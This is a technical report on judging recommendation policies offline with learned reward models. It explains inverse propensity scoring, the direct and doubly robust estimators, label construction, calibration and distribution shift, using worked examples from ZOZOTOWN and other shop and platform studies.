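# Judging recommendation policies offline with an ensemble of learned reward models

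## Why score a recommendation policy before any user sees it?

A recommender system is software that picks a few items to show each user from a catalogue too large to browse. It might choose the clothes on a shop's front page, the next video, or the advertisement beside an article. Companies revise these systems all the time, and most revisions must pass an offline evaluation, a test on records of past visits, before they reach a live user. One kind of offline evaluation trains a model on these records to predict how users respond to items, then averages its predictions for the items the revised system would show. An ensemble combines several such models. The practice draws on off-policy evaluation, the branch of statistics and machine learning that estimates how one decision rule would perform using data produced by a different rule. It also draws on research into measuring a model's uncertainty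 and into what happens when people optimise hard for a learned score.

*Open Bandit Dataset and Pipeline* (Saito, Matsutani and colleagues, 2020) describes a week of records from November 2019, published by the owner of ZOZOTOWN, a large Japanese fashion shop. The shop recommended three items at a time. A *policy* is the rule that maps a user and a situation to the item or list that the user sees, and ZOZOTOWN ran two of them that week. One picked items uniformly at random. The other, Bernoulli Thompson sampling, favoured items that had drawn clicks while still trying the rest. The *logging policy* for a set of records is the policy that was live while they accumulated, and a *candidate policy* is a new policy that has not yet gone live.

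The *reward* is a number that stands for the user's response, such as 1 for a click and 0 for none, or the value of an order. The *policy value* is the average reward a policy would earn if it served real users:

$$V(\pi) = E[\,r(x, \pi(x))\,]$$

Here $x$ is a user in a situation, $\pi(x)$ is what the policy $\pi$ shows to that user, $r(x, a)$ is the expected reward from showing $a$ to $x$, and $E$ is the average over the users who turn up. If the policy involves chance, $E$ also averages over its random choices. In ZOZOTOWN's campaign for all its items, the click rate was 0.35% for the random policy and 0.50% for Thompson sampling, so with clicks as the reward, their values were about 0.0035 and 0.0050.

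Saito and colleagues could get those two numbers by counting, because both policies were live in an *A/B test*, an experiment that randomly assigns users to different policies. In this case, the test randomly assigned each impression (one showing to one user) rather than each user.

### Why live tests are scarce

The main problem with comparing policies by counting clicks is that small differences take large samples to detect. A rule of thumb in *Some Statistical and Data Challenges When Building Early-Stage Digital Experimentation and Measurement* (2024) puts the sample that each group needs at $16\sigma^2/\theta^2$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the reward and $\theta$ is the smallest difference worth detecting, so halving the difference quadruples the sample. By this rule, telling ZOZOTOWN's two policies apart takes roughly 25,000 to 35,000 impressions per group, which a large shop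 can easily collect. But one of those policies is random recommendation, which is easy to beat. If a new candidate raised the better policy's click rate by a fiftieth, from 0.50% to 0.51%, detecting the gain would take about 8 million impressions per group. That is 16 million in all, more than the roughly 13.5 million that the whole campaign logged in its week.

Experimenters run online tests for whole weeks to even out weekday and weekend behaviour, as *Effect Size Estimation for Duration Recommendation in Online Experiments* (2023) notes. Running a test for longer often improves its precision less than one would hope. *Setting the duration of online A/B experiments* (2024), which averages over 500 experiments at YouTube, found that with a fixed number of users the confidence interval often narrows much more slowly than one over the square root of the duration. This is presumably because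 the same people return each day and behave much as they did before.

Long experiments also expose some users to worse recommendations and delay other improvements, a problem that Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026) stress for streaming services in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*. A company with dozens of candidates therefore cannot try them all live. In *Beyond IPS*, Malmir, Radwan and colleagues (2026) at Meta describe using offline evaluation to catch bad models before they reach real traffic and to choose which candidates get the few experimental slots. *Offline A/B Testing of Slate Recommendation Systems with LLMs* (2025) describes the same arrangement as a funnel, in which offline estimates narrow the set of candidates and a live experiment decides among those that remain.

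### What accuracy on the log measures

A simple way to estimate how well a policy will perform is to measure its predictive accuracy. Most recommendation policies contain a model that predicts users' responses, and engineers can check its predictions against the log. One common measure is AUC, the chance that the model scores a randomly drawn clicked impression higher than a randomly drawn unclicked one. Another is log-loss, which penalises confident wrong predictions most heavily. Ranking metrics such as Recall@20 measure how often the item a user later chose is among the system's top twenty.

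All of these metrics measure how well a model fits past behaviour under the live policy. A candidate policy's value depends on how users would respond to what it would show instead. A model may predict clicks on coats very well because the shop has been showing coats, then fill the page with umbrellas, which hardly anyone in the log saw. Its AUC on the log would barely reflect how well it predicts clicks on umbrellas. In advertising, two models with identical AUC can also distribute impressions quite differently. Malmir, Nassif and colleagues (2026) point out in *Impression Share Prediction* that a model's predictions feed into auctions in which many advertisers' budgets interact, so a more accurate model can move impressions from high-priority goals to low-priority ones and make the total outcome worse.

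The usual offline metrics can carry some information about live results. In *Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact*, Wilm and Normann (2025) split the traffic of the German shop OTTO into five groups for two weeks, about 26.5 million impressions, and served each group a differently tuned version of one model. A 1% rise in Recall@20 went with a 0.9% rise in click rate, but also with a 0.2% fall in the share of clicks that led to an order. Aouali, Benhalloum and colleagues (2021) argue in *Offline Evaluation of Reward-Optimizing Recommender Systems*, a position paper mostly from the advertising company Criteo, that the usual metrics track live results too poorly to indicate whether a candidate will succeed, which looks too strong as a general claim. Still, OTTO needed a live experiment to learn which outcome rose with Recall@20 and which fell, and because all five versions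 came from a single model, the relationship may not hold for a candidate of a different design.

### The missing outcomes

A log records users' responses only to the items the logging policy showed them, and no choice of metric can supply the missing responses. ZOZOTOWN's main campaign had 80 items, so when a visitor saw three of them, the log had no record of how she would have responded to the other 77. More traffic of the same kind does not fill the gap, because the logging policy keeps showing the same items more often, and the log over-represents them.

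The analyst also cannot assign a zero to every item a user did not click. The user may never have seen the item, so a missing interaction need not mean dislike, according to *Counterfactual Risk Minimization with IPS-Weighted BPR and Self-Normalized Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2025). *On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems* (2026) treats this combination of sparse and biased records as a threat to the validity of offline comparisons in general.

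### Reweighting the log

There is a classical remedy, and it works without any model of the user. It requires that the logging policy made its choices partly at random and that someone recorded the probabilities. The probability with which the logging policy showed a given item is that item's *propensity*. *Inverse propensity scoring* (IPS) takes each logged reward and multiplies it by how much more often the candidate policy would show the item:

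$$\hat V_{\text{IPS}}(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\pi(a_i \mid x_i)}{\pi_0(a_i \mid x_i)}\, r_i$$

where $\pi_0$ is the logging policy, $n$ is the number of logged events, and $a_i$ and $r_i$ are the item and the reward in event $i$. Take a shop with one slot and two products. The logging policy shows the coat 80% of the time and the umbrella 20%; the candidate does the reverse. The log has three rows.

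| Item shown | Logging probability | Candidate probability | Weight | Reward | Weight × reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coat | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Coat | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Umbrella | 0.2 | 0.8 | 4 | 1 | 4 |

The umbrella row counts four times because the candidate would produce four times as many rows like it. The estimate is (0.25 + 0 + 4) / 3, or about 1.42 clicks per impression, which is impossible. If the third user had not clicked, it would have been 0.08. IPS is unbiased, meaning that these errors cancel over many logs, provided that the logging policy gives some probability to everything the candidate might show. The estimate from any single log can still be far off, and the largest errors come from rare items with large weights. *Meta Off-Policy Estimation* (Jeunen, 2025) describes both the original estimator and a self-normalised variant, which divides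 by the sum of the weights instead of by $n$. Here the variant gives 4.25 / 4.5, or 0.94, which is a possible click rate, but without the umbrella click it would also drop, to 0.06.

The accuracy of IPS therefore depends on *overlap*, the extent to which the log contains the user-item pairs that the candidate policy would produce. Douglas and colleagues simulated a catalogue of 10,000 items and a candidate policy that spreads its choices over the best ten. When the logging policy concentrated on items with high estimated reward, 1,000 observations gave as accurate an estimate as 100,000 from a logging policy that chose uniformly at random.

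### Why many production systems cannot use it

ZOZOTOWN's data suit IPS unusually well because both policies were randomized and the published records include the probability of each item appearing in each position. Large commercial systems tend to lack one or both of these features.

Many logging policies are deterministic, or close to it, because choosing at random among a vast number of items is inefficient and risky. A deterministic policy always shows the same list to the same user in the same situation. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (Tanaka, Muroi and colleagues, 2026) gives a toy example with three items, which allow six orderings. The logging policy always shows the first ordering, and the candidate would show it a tenth of the time, so that ordering gets a weight of 0.1. The weights for the other five would require dividing by zero,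 and because those orderings never appear in the log, IPS in effect counts their reward as zero. If all six orderings were equally good, the estimate would be a tenth of the candidate's true value.

Adding a little randomness to the logging policy does not make the method reliable when the catalogue is large. Aouali and colleagues imagine a billion logged impressions spread evenly over a thousand kinds of user, with a million and one items to choose from. The logging policy shows its top-ranked item 99% of the time and a random other item the remaining 1%. Each kind of user then has a million impressions, of which 10,000 are of items picked at random from a million, so nearly every item picked this way is shown only once. If the true click rate of those items is 1%, about a hundred of them will have one showing and one click. Each had a propensity of one in a hundred million, so for a candidate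 policy that always shows such an item, the single click gets a weight of a hundred million. Dividing by the million impressions gives an estimated click rate of 10,000%. Engineers can cap the weights, but then whether an item with one click from one showing beats the current system depends on the cap.

The problem is harder when a policy fills more than one slot. A *slate* is an ordered list of items that a user sees together, and the number of possible slates grows quickly. There are 492,960 ways to fill three positions from 80 items, and about $10^{40}$ ways to fill ten positions from 10,000 items, so a log will almost never contain the exact slate a candidate policy would show. Saito and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that a click depends only on the item and its position, not on the neighbouring items. This assumption is common in the industry, and their method depends heavily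 on it.

In advertising, there may be no propensity to record, because the ranking model is only one of several stages that determine what appears on the screen. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Ads Ranking Models through Domain Adaptation* (Radwan, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2024) lists auctions, the mixing of ads with ordinary posts, publishers' rules and the logic of the phone app as other influences. A usable propensity would have to account for all of these. The live system also changes while the log accumulates, so the data come from a shifting mixture of policies.

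Malmir and colleagues, in *Beyond IPS*, estimated the missing weights from the output of a classifier trained to guess which policy had produced an impression. They tested the method on traffic from a Meta system, using five candidates whose live results they knew. IPS with these weights picked the best candidate in 24% of 50 random subsamples, compared with the 20% expected from random choice. An ordinary model of user response picked it in 36%, and a model that gave extra weight to events resembling the candidates' choices picked it in 40%. But IPS estimated the candidates' values more accurately, with an average error of about 4%, compared with 12 to 14% for the two models. The best candidates were nearly tied, so the test was hard and the ranking of the methods is uncertain.

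### Reward models, and two uses for them

Practitioners in this position use *reward models*, which are trained on logged events to predict the reward of showing a given item or list to a given user. A reward model needs no propensities, and it can predict a reward for the umbrella even if no similar user ever saw one. Radwan and colleagues pair theirs with a simulator of the serving system. The simulator runs each stored request through the candidate and collects the advertisements the system would have shown, and the reward model predicts the response to them. Averaging such predictions is the *direct method* of off-policy evaluation. The *doubly robust estimator* adds a reweighted correction for the reward model's errors on logged events. An *ensemble* is several reward models trained for the same task with different seeds, data or designs, whose predictions the evaluator combines.

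The missing outcomes are predicted rather than observed. Where the new policy has little overlap with the logging policy, the reward model extrapolates from other users and items, and the log can't be used to check those predictions directly.

A company can also use a reward model to train a policy, adjusting the policy to increase its predicted reward. In this report, *judge* refers only to a frozen reward model or ensemble that scores a finished policy. The two uses are easy to confuse because the same model can do both. But training against a model fits the policy to the model's mistakes as well as its correct predictions, so a high score from that model afterwards is weak evidence that the policy would serve users better. *Over-optimisation* means raising a judge's score in ways that leave the true policy value unchanged or lower it.

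## What do the reward models learn from user events, and what do those events leave out?

A reward model learns from a table with one row per impression and one column for the reward. Engineers have to build that table from a log, which holds page views, clicks, orders and later visits as separate streams of events, and they must decide which later event belongs to which impression. Two teams that start from the same log can build different tables, and their models may then score different policies highest.

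### From events to labels

Clicks are usually easy to join, because a click carries an identifier for the impression it came from, but orders are harder. A shopper may search for a coat, change the search four times and buy after the fifth, and any of the five results pages may have contributed to the sale. Ebrahimzadeh, Monga and colleagues (2024), in *Ranking Policy Learning via Marketplace Expected Value Estimation From Observational Data*, compared two rules for dividing the credit. The tight rule gives all of it to the last search page before the purchase. The loose rule shares it equally among all the searches in the session that retrieved the item, including those where the shopper never saw it. The eBay team trained a ranking policy on each set of labels and ran both live. Overall results barely differed, but the loose rule's policy produced about 4% more purchases among shoppers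 who bought expensive goods and about 1% fewer among those who bought the cheapest. People search for longer before an expensive purchase, so the tight rule discards more of what led to it. A reward model trained on either set of labels would presumably have the same bias as the policy trained on that set.

The designer also chooses which event to use as the label. Clicks are plentiful and arrive at once. Orders are rarer, and a return visit is a response to the whole session, so it can't be attributed to any single item. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop of 18 people from platforms and universities. A common view there was that actions which take some effort, such as a long comment or a bookmark, are better predictors of whether a user will keep coming back than quick ones are. YouTube acted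 on a similar idea in 2012, when it stopped maximising clicks alone and added watch time. It reported that clicks fell at first and that retention rose in the long run.

Items that were shown to the user but not clicked are labeled zero. They are more reliable negatives than items that were never shown, though some were below the point where the user stopped scrolling and so were never seen. Unclicked items vastly outnumber clicked ones, so teams often keep only a sample. Ebrahimzadeh and colleagues kept three random unclicked items per page.

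The engineers then split the table by date, for example training on the first three weeks and testing on the fourth. A random split could put a user's Tuesday morning visit in the training set and her Tuesday afternoon visit in the test set, and the model could do well by memorising what she wanted that day. The reward model has to predict future visits, so it should be tested on visits later than those it was trained on. If labels arrive late, a gap between the two periods is also needed. When an order can come up to a week after a visit, some of the zeros in the last week of training rows will later turn into ones.

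### What the loss makes the model predict

The loss, which training minimises, determines what the model's output means. Log-loss on clicks pushes the output towards the probability of a click, and squared error on order value pushes it towards the average order value. Absolute error pushes it towards the median order value, which is zero because most impressions lead to no order, so a model trained this way could score every policy zero. With squared error, a few very large orders can dominate the loss. Ebrahimzadeh and colleagues found the same noise when they weighted sessions by revenue, and they replaced individual prices with price bands.

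Many ranking policies train on a pairwise loss, which depends only on the difference in score between an item the user chose and one the user ignored. The eBay team used one because differences in merit are easier to estimate than merit itself. This works for a policy, which only has to sort items. But adding the same amount to every score on a page leaves the loss unchanged, so the average score is not a click rate. The direct method needs an average that can be interpreted as a quantity like that.

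### Checking calibration

A model is calibrated if it predicts as many events as occur. The usual check divides predicted events by observed events on the held-out period, and a ratio of 1 is ideal. Suppose a shop tests its click model on a later week, with these invented results:

| Items | Impressions | Predicted clicks | Observed clicks | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coats | 150,000 | 600 | 750 | 0.80 |
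| Umbrellas | 50,000 | 440 | 250 | 1.76 |
| All | 200,000 | 1,040 | 1,000 | 1.04 |

Chance moves a count of 1,000 clicks by about 32, or 3%, so the overall ratio of 1.04 looks consistent with chance. The errors in the two product rows look too large for that. The model is off by 190 clicks for the umbrella, where chance would move the count by about 16.

The errors cancel only because the live policy shows three coats for every umbrella. Both products have an observed click rate of 0.50%, but the model predicts 0.40% for coats and 0.88% for umbrellas. A candidate policy that showed umbrellas on 80% of impressions would get a predicted click rate of 0.78%, against 0.52% for the live policy. The predicted gain is about 50%, but the true gain would be zero if the observed rates held. A single ratio for the whole log is therefore of little use to an evaluator. The shop needs ratios for the segments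 in which its candidates differ from the live policy, so that it can rescale the predictions in each. Errors on recommendations missing from the log need separate treatment because rescaling does not correct them.

Sampling the negatives can easily distort the ratio of predicted to actual clicks. Suppose 10,000 impressions produce 50 clicks, a rate of 0.5%. If the engineers keep all the clicks but only a tenth of the 9,950 ignored impressions, the model learns a rate of 50 in 1,045, or 4.8%, and its ratio is nearly 10. Multiplying the predicted odds by one tenth restores the original rate. A ranking policy can skip this correction, since the items stay in the same order without it.

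A reward model can be calibrated and still be little help in comparing recommendations. *Probabilistic Rank and Reward* (Aouali, Ait Sidi Hammou and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a user who likes technology. She has a 9% probability of clicking something if the page shows a phone and a microphone, and a 3% probability if it shows a shoe and a pillow. According to the paper, the features that best predict a click are usually unrelated to the items. They are the size and visibility of the slate and how active the user is in general. A model that used only those features could fit the log well but would hardly distinguish one policy from another. The paper's own model includes them but keeps them separate from the features that describe the user's interests and the items, so that clicks due to a user's general activity are not attributed to good recommendations.

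### Position and exposure

People click the top item on a page partly because it is at the top. The standard way to separate the two causes treats a click as the product of two probabilities:

$$P(\text{click on } a \text{ in slot } k) = P(\text{user examines slot } k) \times P(\text{user wants } a)$$

The log does not record what the user looked at, so a company has to estimate the first factor. It can swap items between slots at random and measure how the click rate changes, or it can use a model to infer the factor from ordinary logs. As Ebrahimzadeh and colleagues note, most practitioners instead assume a standard curve, $1/\log_2(k+1)$, which gives 1 for the first slot, 0.63 for the second and 0.5 for the third. An item with a click rate of 1% in the third slot then counts as one that 2% of users want. The same curve is used for phones and desktops, and for hurried and patient shoppers,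 though it is unlikely to fit them all.

A policy only has to estimate what users want, so it can drop position after using it to clean the labels. A judge needs position again because it predicts the clicks that a candidate's page would receive. It must multiply each item's appeal by the examination probability of the slot where the candidate would place it.

Exposure bias arises because the live policy chooses which users see an item. It shows umbrellas to people it predicts will want them, so the click rate for umbrellas in the log describes those people. If the policy used local weather but the reward model lacks it, the model will apply the high click rate of users in rainy places to users everywhere. Where propensities are available, weighting each row by the inverse of its propensity corrects for this. Some companies show random items to a small share of visitors, which costs a little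 revenue but produces rows without exposure bias.

Selection can also create patterns that hold only among the items shown. Cunningham and colleagues describe a feed that ranks posts by both predicted engagement and quality. A poor post gets in only if it is very engaging, so quality and engagement can appear to conflict more among the posts users see than in the whole pool. A model trained on that feed may learn the conflict as if it were a fact about users.

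### Late outcomes and several objectives

Some of the most valuable outcomes are missing when the evaluator needs them. *A General Framework for Off-Policy Learning with Partially-Observed Reward* (Takehi, Asami and colleagues, 2025) gives several examples: online shops may wait weeks for an order to register, streaming services get ratings only from the users who leave them, and subscription businesses learn about retention over months. A team can wait for the labels and work with an old log. It can also count missing orders as zeros, but if only 60% of the eventual orders have arrived, the model will predict 40% too few, and the underestimate will be largest for policies that promote goods people take a long time to buy.

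The alternative is to use early signals such as clicks and time spent on the page, which are available for every row. Takehi and colleagues describe the choice as a trade-off between noise and bias, because few orders have been observed and the many clicks measure something other than orders. Their method uses both. One model predicts the order from the user and the item. A second model also uses the early signals to revise the prediction for every logged event. The orders that have arrived then correct the second model's errors, with extra weight to make up for the missing ones. They built the method to train policies, but the same sum without the training step would estimate a fixed policy's value. The method assumes that the chance of observing an order depends on the user and not on the item shown, which is false in a shop where, for example, sofas take weeks to sell and socks take minutes.

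Even with complete labels, a company that cares about several outcomes has to combine them into one number, usually a weighted sum. The weights can determine which policy scores highest. In another live test, Ebrahimzadeh and colleagues compared a ranking policy trained on clicks with one trained on purchases. The click-trained policy had over 3% more sessions with a click and over 2% fewer sessions with a purchase. Total revenue was about the same, because the lost purchases were mostly of cheap items.

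Suppose that out of 1,000 sessions the purchase-trained policy gets 400 with a click and 20 with a purchase. Taking the changes as exactly 3% and 2%, the click-trained policy gets 412 and 19.6. Give one point for a session with a click and $w$ points for a session with a purchase:

$$412 + 19.6w > 400 + 20w \quad \text{when} \quad w < 30$$

Even if both reward models were perfect, the click-trained policy would win if the company valued a purchase at 25 clicks and lose if it valued one at 35.

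In principle a company could choose the weights that best predict whether users stay, but participants in the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe did not agree on how. Experiments have to be large and long, so they can test only a few combinations of weights. Estimates from ordinary logs are more precise, but users who comment a lot differ from other users in ways that no one records, and those differences bias the weights.

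### One item at a time, or the whole slate

So far the model has scored one item in one slot. The simplest way to judge a page with several slots is to add up the scores. For example, a catalogue might contain an umbrella and coats A and B, which are the same coat from different sellers. Out of every 100 visitors, 6 want the coat and a different 4 want an umbrella. Everyone looks at the first slot of a two-slot page, and half also look at the second. A model trained on pages that never showed both coats together scores each coat at 6% and the umbrella at 4%.

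| Page | Sum of item scores | Sum adjusted for position | Visitors who would click |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coat A, coat B | 12% | 9% | 6% |
| Coat A, umbrella | 10% | 8% | 8% |
| Umbrella, coat A | 10% | 7% | 7% |

The plain sum gives the last two pages the same score, although one gets more clicks. Adjusting for position corrects this, but not the error from the duplicate, because the people who would click coat B have already clicked coat A. The judge still ranks the worst page first. A policy that filled its pages with near-copies of one popular item would score very high. Saito and colleagues' assumption that neighbouring items do not affect a click also leaves out this effect.

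A slate-level model takes the whole page as its input. Aouali and colleagues' model outputs the probability that the user clicks nothing and the probability that she clicks each slot. These add up to one, so the items compete for a single click. In their technology example, the phone in the first slot has a 6% chance of a click beside a microphone and a 4% chance beside a shoe. A model that scored the phone alone would give it the same probability on both pages. The model assumes at most one click per slate, which suits an advertisement or a video home page, where a click replaces what was on the screen, but fits less well in a shop where people open several products in separate tabs.

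Slate-level models also need more logged data. Almost no slate appears twice, so the model has to infer how items interact from slates that share only some of them, and it may infer wrongly. ByteDance still chose this kind of reward model for the production system in *OneTrans-GSR* (2026).

### When users click on what they do not want

Even if a reward model predicted every click probability exactly, the policy it scored highest might still be one that users would rather not have, because people click for many reasons.

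Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested this on Twitter in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. Twitter's ranking relied on predictions of engagement such as replies, retweets and lingering. Over two weeks in February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 users in the United States. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown, using a browser extension, and the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants read both sets in mixed order and said, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

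Overall, users rated tweets from the ranked timeline slightly higher than those from the chronological one, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they rated the ranked political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. The ranking also selected angrier tweets, by 0.47 standard deviations. Twitter's experiments had shown that people spend more time on the site with the ranked timeline. A reward model trained on engagement would therefore have scored the ranked timeline clearly higher, while one trained on users' ratings would have scored the two almost equally overall and the ranked timeline lower for political tweets.

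Engagement and satisfaction agreed on the average tweet, so this result does not show that they are opposed in general. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole, and rating twenty tweets in a row for a survey is not much like ordinary reading. But the political result is hard to reconcile with the idea that engagement simply measures what people want.

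Some of the gap may come from which kinds of engagement the ranking counts, and how heavily. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, studied 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) in autumn 2024. They used a language model to label the values expressed in posts, such as tradition or caring, and compared these with users' stated values. Posts from followed accounts matched users' values moderately well (an average rank correlation of 0.30), but the values that X's ranking amplified matched them negatively (−0.15). Users' likes and reposts lined up with their stated values, but their replies hardly did, and among Democrats the correlation for replies was slightly negative. People reply to posts to argue with them. According to code that Twitter published in 2023, its ranking gave a predicted reply up to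 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Different weights might have narrowed the gap considerably, though the researchers did not test this causally, and their data on individual engagement covered only 961 events from 149 people.

### Surveys and retention as rewards

Companies can reply to this objection that they did not want clicks for their own sake. According to *Ranking by engagement* (2023), their leaders care most about keeping users in the long run and would give up a lot of engagement to do so. If so, the remedy is to train the reward models on a label that tracks long-term retention better than clicks do.

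One candidate is a survey, in which a platform asks a random sample of users whether a post was worth their time, then trains a model to predict the answer for everyone else. Clicks come disproportionately from a small group of very active users, and random sampling avoids this problem. Cunningham and colleagues report that five of the seven platforms at their workshop already used such surveys. But one platform put the typical correlation between predicted and actual answers at about 0.2, so the predictions account for roughly 4% of the variation in the answers. Answers also shift with the wording of the question, and on five-point scales most people choose 4 or 5. Several platforms said that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention, but Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence for this.

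Since then, Meta has published some evidence for the short term. In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) asked viewers right after a recommended video how likely they were to come back for more like it. They collected 63,708 answers in 18 countries. Adding the answer to a model of next-day return raised its accuracy from 78% to 83%. Answers to two older questions, about whether the video was worth the viewer's time or matched their interests, did not improve accuracy significantly. These figures come from cross-validation, which ordinarily mixes dates, and only from users who had answered the survey. For everyone else, the system must predict the answer, which is harder.

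The team did this with a second model and used its predictions to move videos up or down in the ranking. In a 14-day live test, sessions per user rose by 0.030%, with a margin of error of 0.026, and clicks on "not interested" fell by 2.6%. The signal helped a little, but the test compared it with having no such adjustment, so an older survey question might have done as well. The second model would need work before it could be used to judge policies. The team trained it without neutral answers, so its average prediction is not the share of all viewers who intend to return.

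Next-day return is a surrogate, a quick measure that stands in for a slow one. A surrogate is safe to use if a policy affects the long-run outcome only through it. Past data can't show that this holds for a new policy, which may raise the surrogate in a way that earlier policies never did. Takehi and colleagues similarly call the fit between early signals and the real target untestable.

In some known cases, the early change in user activity was the opposite of the later one. Cunningham and colleagues recount that Facebook removed some of its penalties for low-quality posts, mainly clickbait and pages stuffed with advertisements, for a random group of users. After a month, the group saw about 0.4% more posts than other users, but after two years it was less active. When YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but had overtaken the comparison group's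 by three months. A reward model trained on a few weeks of activity would have favored the worse policy in both cases.

### Users who change

These reversals come from an assumption in the definition of policy value. The definition treats each visit as a separate draw from the same population of users, whichever policy is live. In reality, the page users see today affects who comes back tomorrow and in what mood.

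Ignoring how often users leave can reverse the ranking of two policies. Suppose policy A gets 10 clicks per user per week and loses 2% of its users each week, while policy B gets 9 clicks and loses 1%. A one-step evaluation scores A 11% higher. Over a user's whole time on the site, however, A gets an average of 10/0.02 = 500 clicks and B gets 9/0.01 = 900.

Users who stay also change. As Milli and colleagues point out, they follow accounts that the ranking shows them. People who write posts also learn what the ranking rewards and produce more of it. Epstein and colleagues suggest a loop in which people reply to posts they dislike, the system learns to show them more of those posts, and they reply again. A one-step model counts each of those replies as a success.

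A retention label lets the reward include some later effects of recommendations, but each return visit follows dozens of recommendations, and the log does not show which of them brought the user back. Reinforcement learning offers methods for dividing credit among a sequence of decisions, but they require modeling how users change between decisions. The most direct evidence of long-term effects comes from keeping people on one policy for a long time. Cunningham and colleagues report that several platforms have kept groups of users on a chronological feed for months or years, and that these users spent much less time on the site for as long as the experiment ran. This evidence is not available for a new candidate policy, because no group of users has been on it for that long.

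## How is a policy's score computed, and when is it wrong?

With a trained reward model, a team can score a candidate policy by the direct method, which is a loop over stored requests:

1. Set aside logged requests that played no part in training the model, each with what the system knew about the user at the time.
2. Run the candidate policy on each request and record what it would show.
3. Predict the reward of showing that item or list to that user.
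4. Average the predictions.
5. Score the logging policy with the same model on the same requests, and compare the two averages.

The first four steps compute

$$\hat V_{\text{DM}}(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \hat r(x_i, \pi(x_i))$$

where $\hat r$ is the reward model and $x_1, \dots, x_n$ are the requests. If the candidate chooses at random among several items, the evaluator predicts a reward for each and weights the predictions by the candidate's probabilities. The users' actual responses to these requests appear nowhere in the formula, so everything the score contains about users comes from the model.

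Step 2 requires a way to reproduce the candidate's choices. For the production test in *Beyond IPS*, Malmir and colleagues used shadow mode, in which a candidate scores requests alongside the live policy and the system stores the candidate's choices without showing them to users.

Step 5 is needed even though the log already records what the live policy earned, because comparing two predictions cancels most of the error they share. In the same production test, an ordinary reward model misjudged the live policy's value by 14.4% on average and the five candidates' values by 13.3% to 15.2%. Errors so similar in size probably had a common cause and the same sign. Comparing a candidate's predicted click rate with the live policy's observed one would therefore show a gain or loss of about 14% even if the two policies were equally good.

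Step 5 removes only the errors that the two policies share. The dangerous errors affect only the candidate policy, and they arise when it shows users things that the live policy did not.

### A niche item for everyone

Suppose a shop receives 10,000 requests, of which 1,000 come from fans of a niche item. The live policy shows each fan the niche item with 50% probability and a popular item otherwise. All other users see a popular item.

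| User | Item shown | Impressions | Click rate | Clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan | Niche | 500 | 20% | 100 |
| Fan | Popular | 500 | 10% | 50 |
| Other | Popular | 9,000 | 10% | 900 |

The live policy earns 1,050 clicks, or 0.105 per request. A candidate policy would show the niche item to everyone, so the model has to predict 9,000 responses of a kind the log does not contain. Fans and other users click the popular item equally often, and nothing else in the log suggests the two groups differ. A model that gives each item a single click rate therefore fits the log perfectly. It predicts 0.20 for the niche item whoever sees it, so the candidate scores 0.20, which is 90% higher than the live policy.

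If the other users would actually click the niche item 4% of the time, the candidate would earn 1,000 × 0.20 + 9,000 × 0.04 = 560 clicks. Its true value would be 0.056, and the shop would lose almost half its clicks by launching it.

The checks on the log do not detect this. The ratio of predicted to observed clicks is exactly 1 for both items, and it would stay near 1 in a later week under the same live policy. The score also looks very precise, because the prediction is 0.20 for every request and a confidence interval computed from the predictions would have zero width. The case is extreme, but it fits the usual description of the method: the variance is generally low and the bias (the average error over many logs) is uncontrolled. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) repeats this description.

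This problem is called distribution shift. The model learned from user-item pairs that one policy produced, and the evaluator applies it to pairs that another would produce. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (Dudík, Langford and Li, 2011) points out that the model is trained without regard to the candidate policy, so it may be accurate mainly on pairs the candidate would never produce.

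### What the corrections do with missing rows

Written out, the doubly robust estimator is

$$\hat V_{\text{DR}}(\pi) = \hat V_{\text{DM}}(\pi) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\pi(a_i \mid x_i)}{\pi_0(a_i \mid x_i)}\,\bigl(r_i - \hat r(x_i, a_i)\bigr)$$

The bracket is the model's error on a logged event, and the fraction is the weight IPS applies to that event's reward. If the model predicts too many clicks on events that resemble the candidate's choices, the sum is negative and lowers the score.

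In the niche example, only the 500 fans who saw the niche item have nonzero weight. The candidate policy would always show them the item and the live policy showed it half the time, so each fan's weight is 2. The model predicted 100 clicks from these fans and they made 100, so the correction is zero.

| Method | Calculation | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Direct method | 0.20 for every request | 0.200 |
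| IPS | 2 × 100 / 10,000 | 0.020 |
| Self-normalised IPS | 2 × 100 / (2 × 500) | 0.200 |
| Doubly robust | 0.200 + 0 | 0.200 |
| True value | | 0.056 |

*Off-Policy Evaluation of Candidate Generators in Two-Stage Recommender Systems* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives formulas for these two errors, which do not shrink as the log grows. IPS leaves out whatever the candidate would earn from pairs that cannot occur in the log, here 0.9 × 0.04 = 0.036. The doubly robust estimate still includes the model's error on those pairs, here 0.9 × (0.20 − 0.04) = 0.144.

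Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, call such pairs blind spots and measure the problem by the share of the candidate policy's choices that fall in them. Here that share is 0.9.

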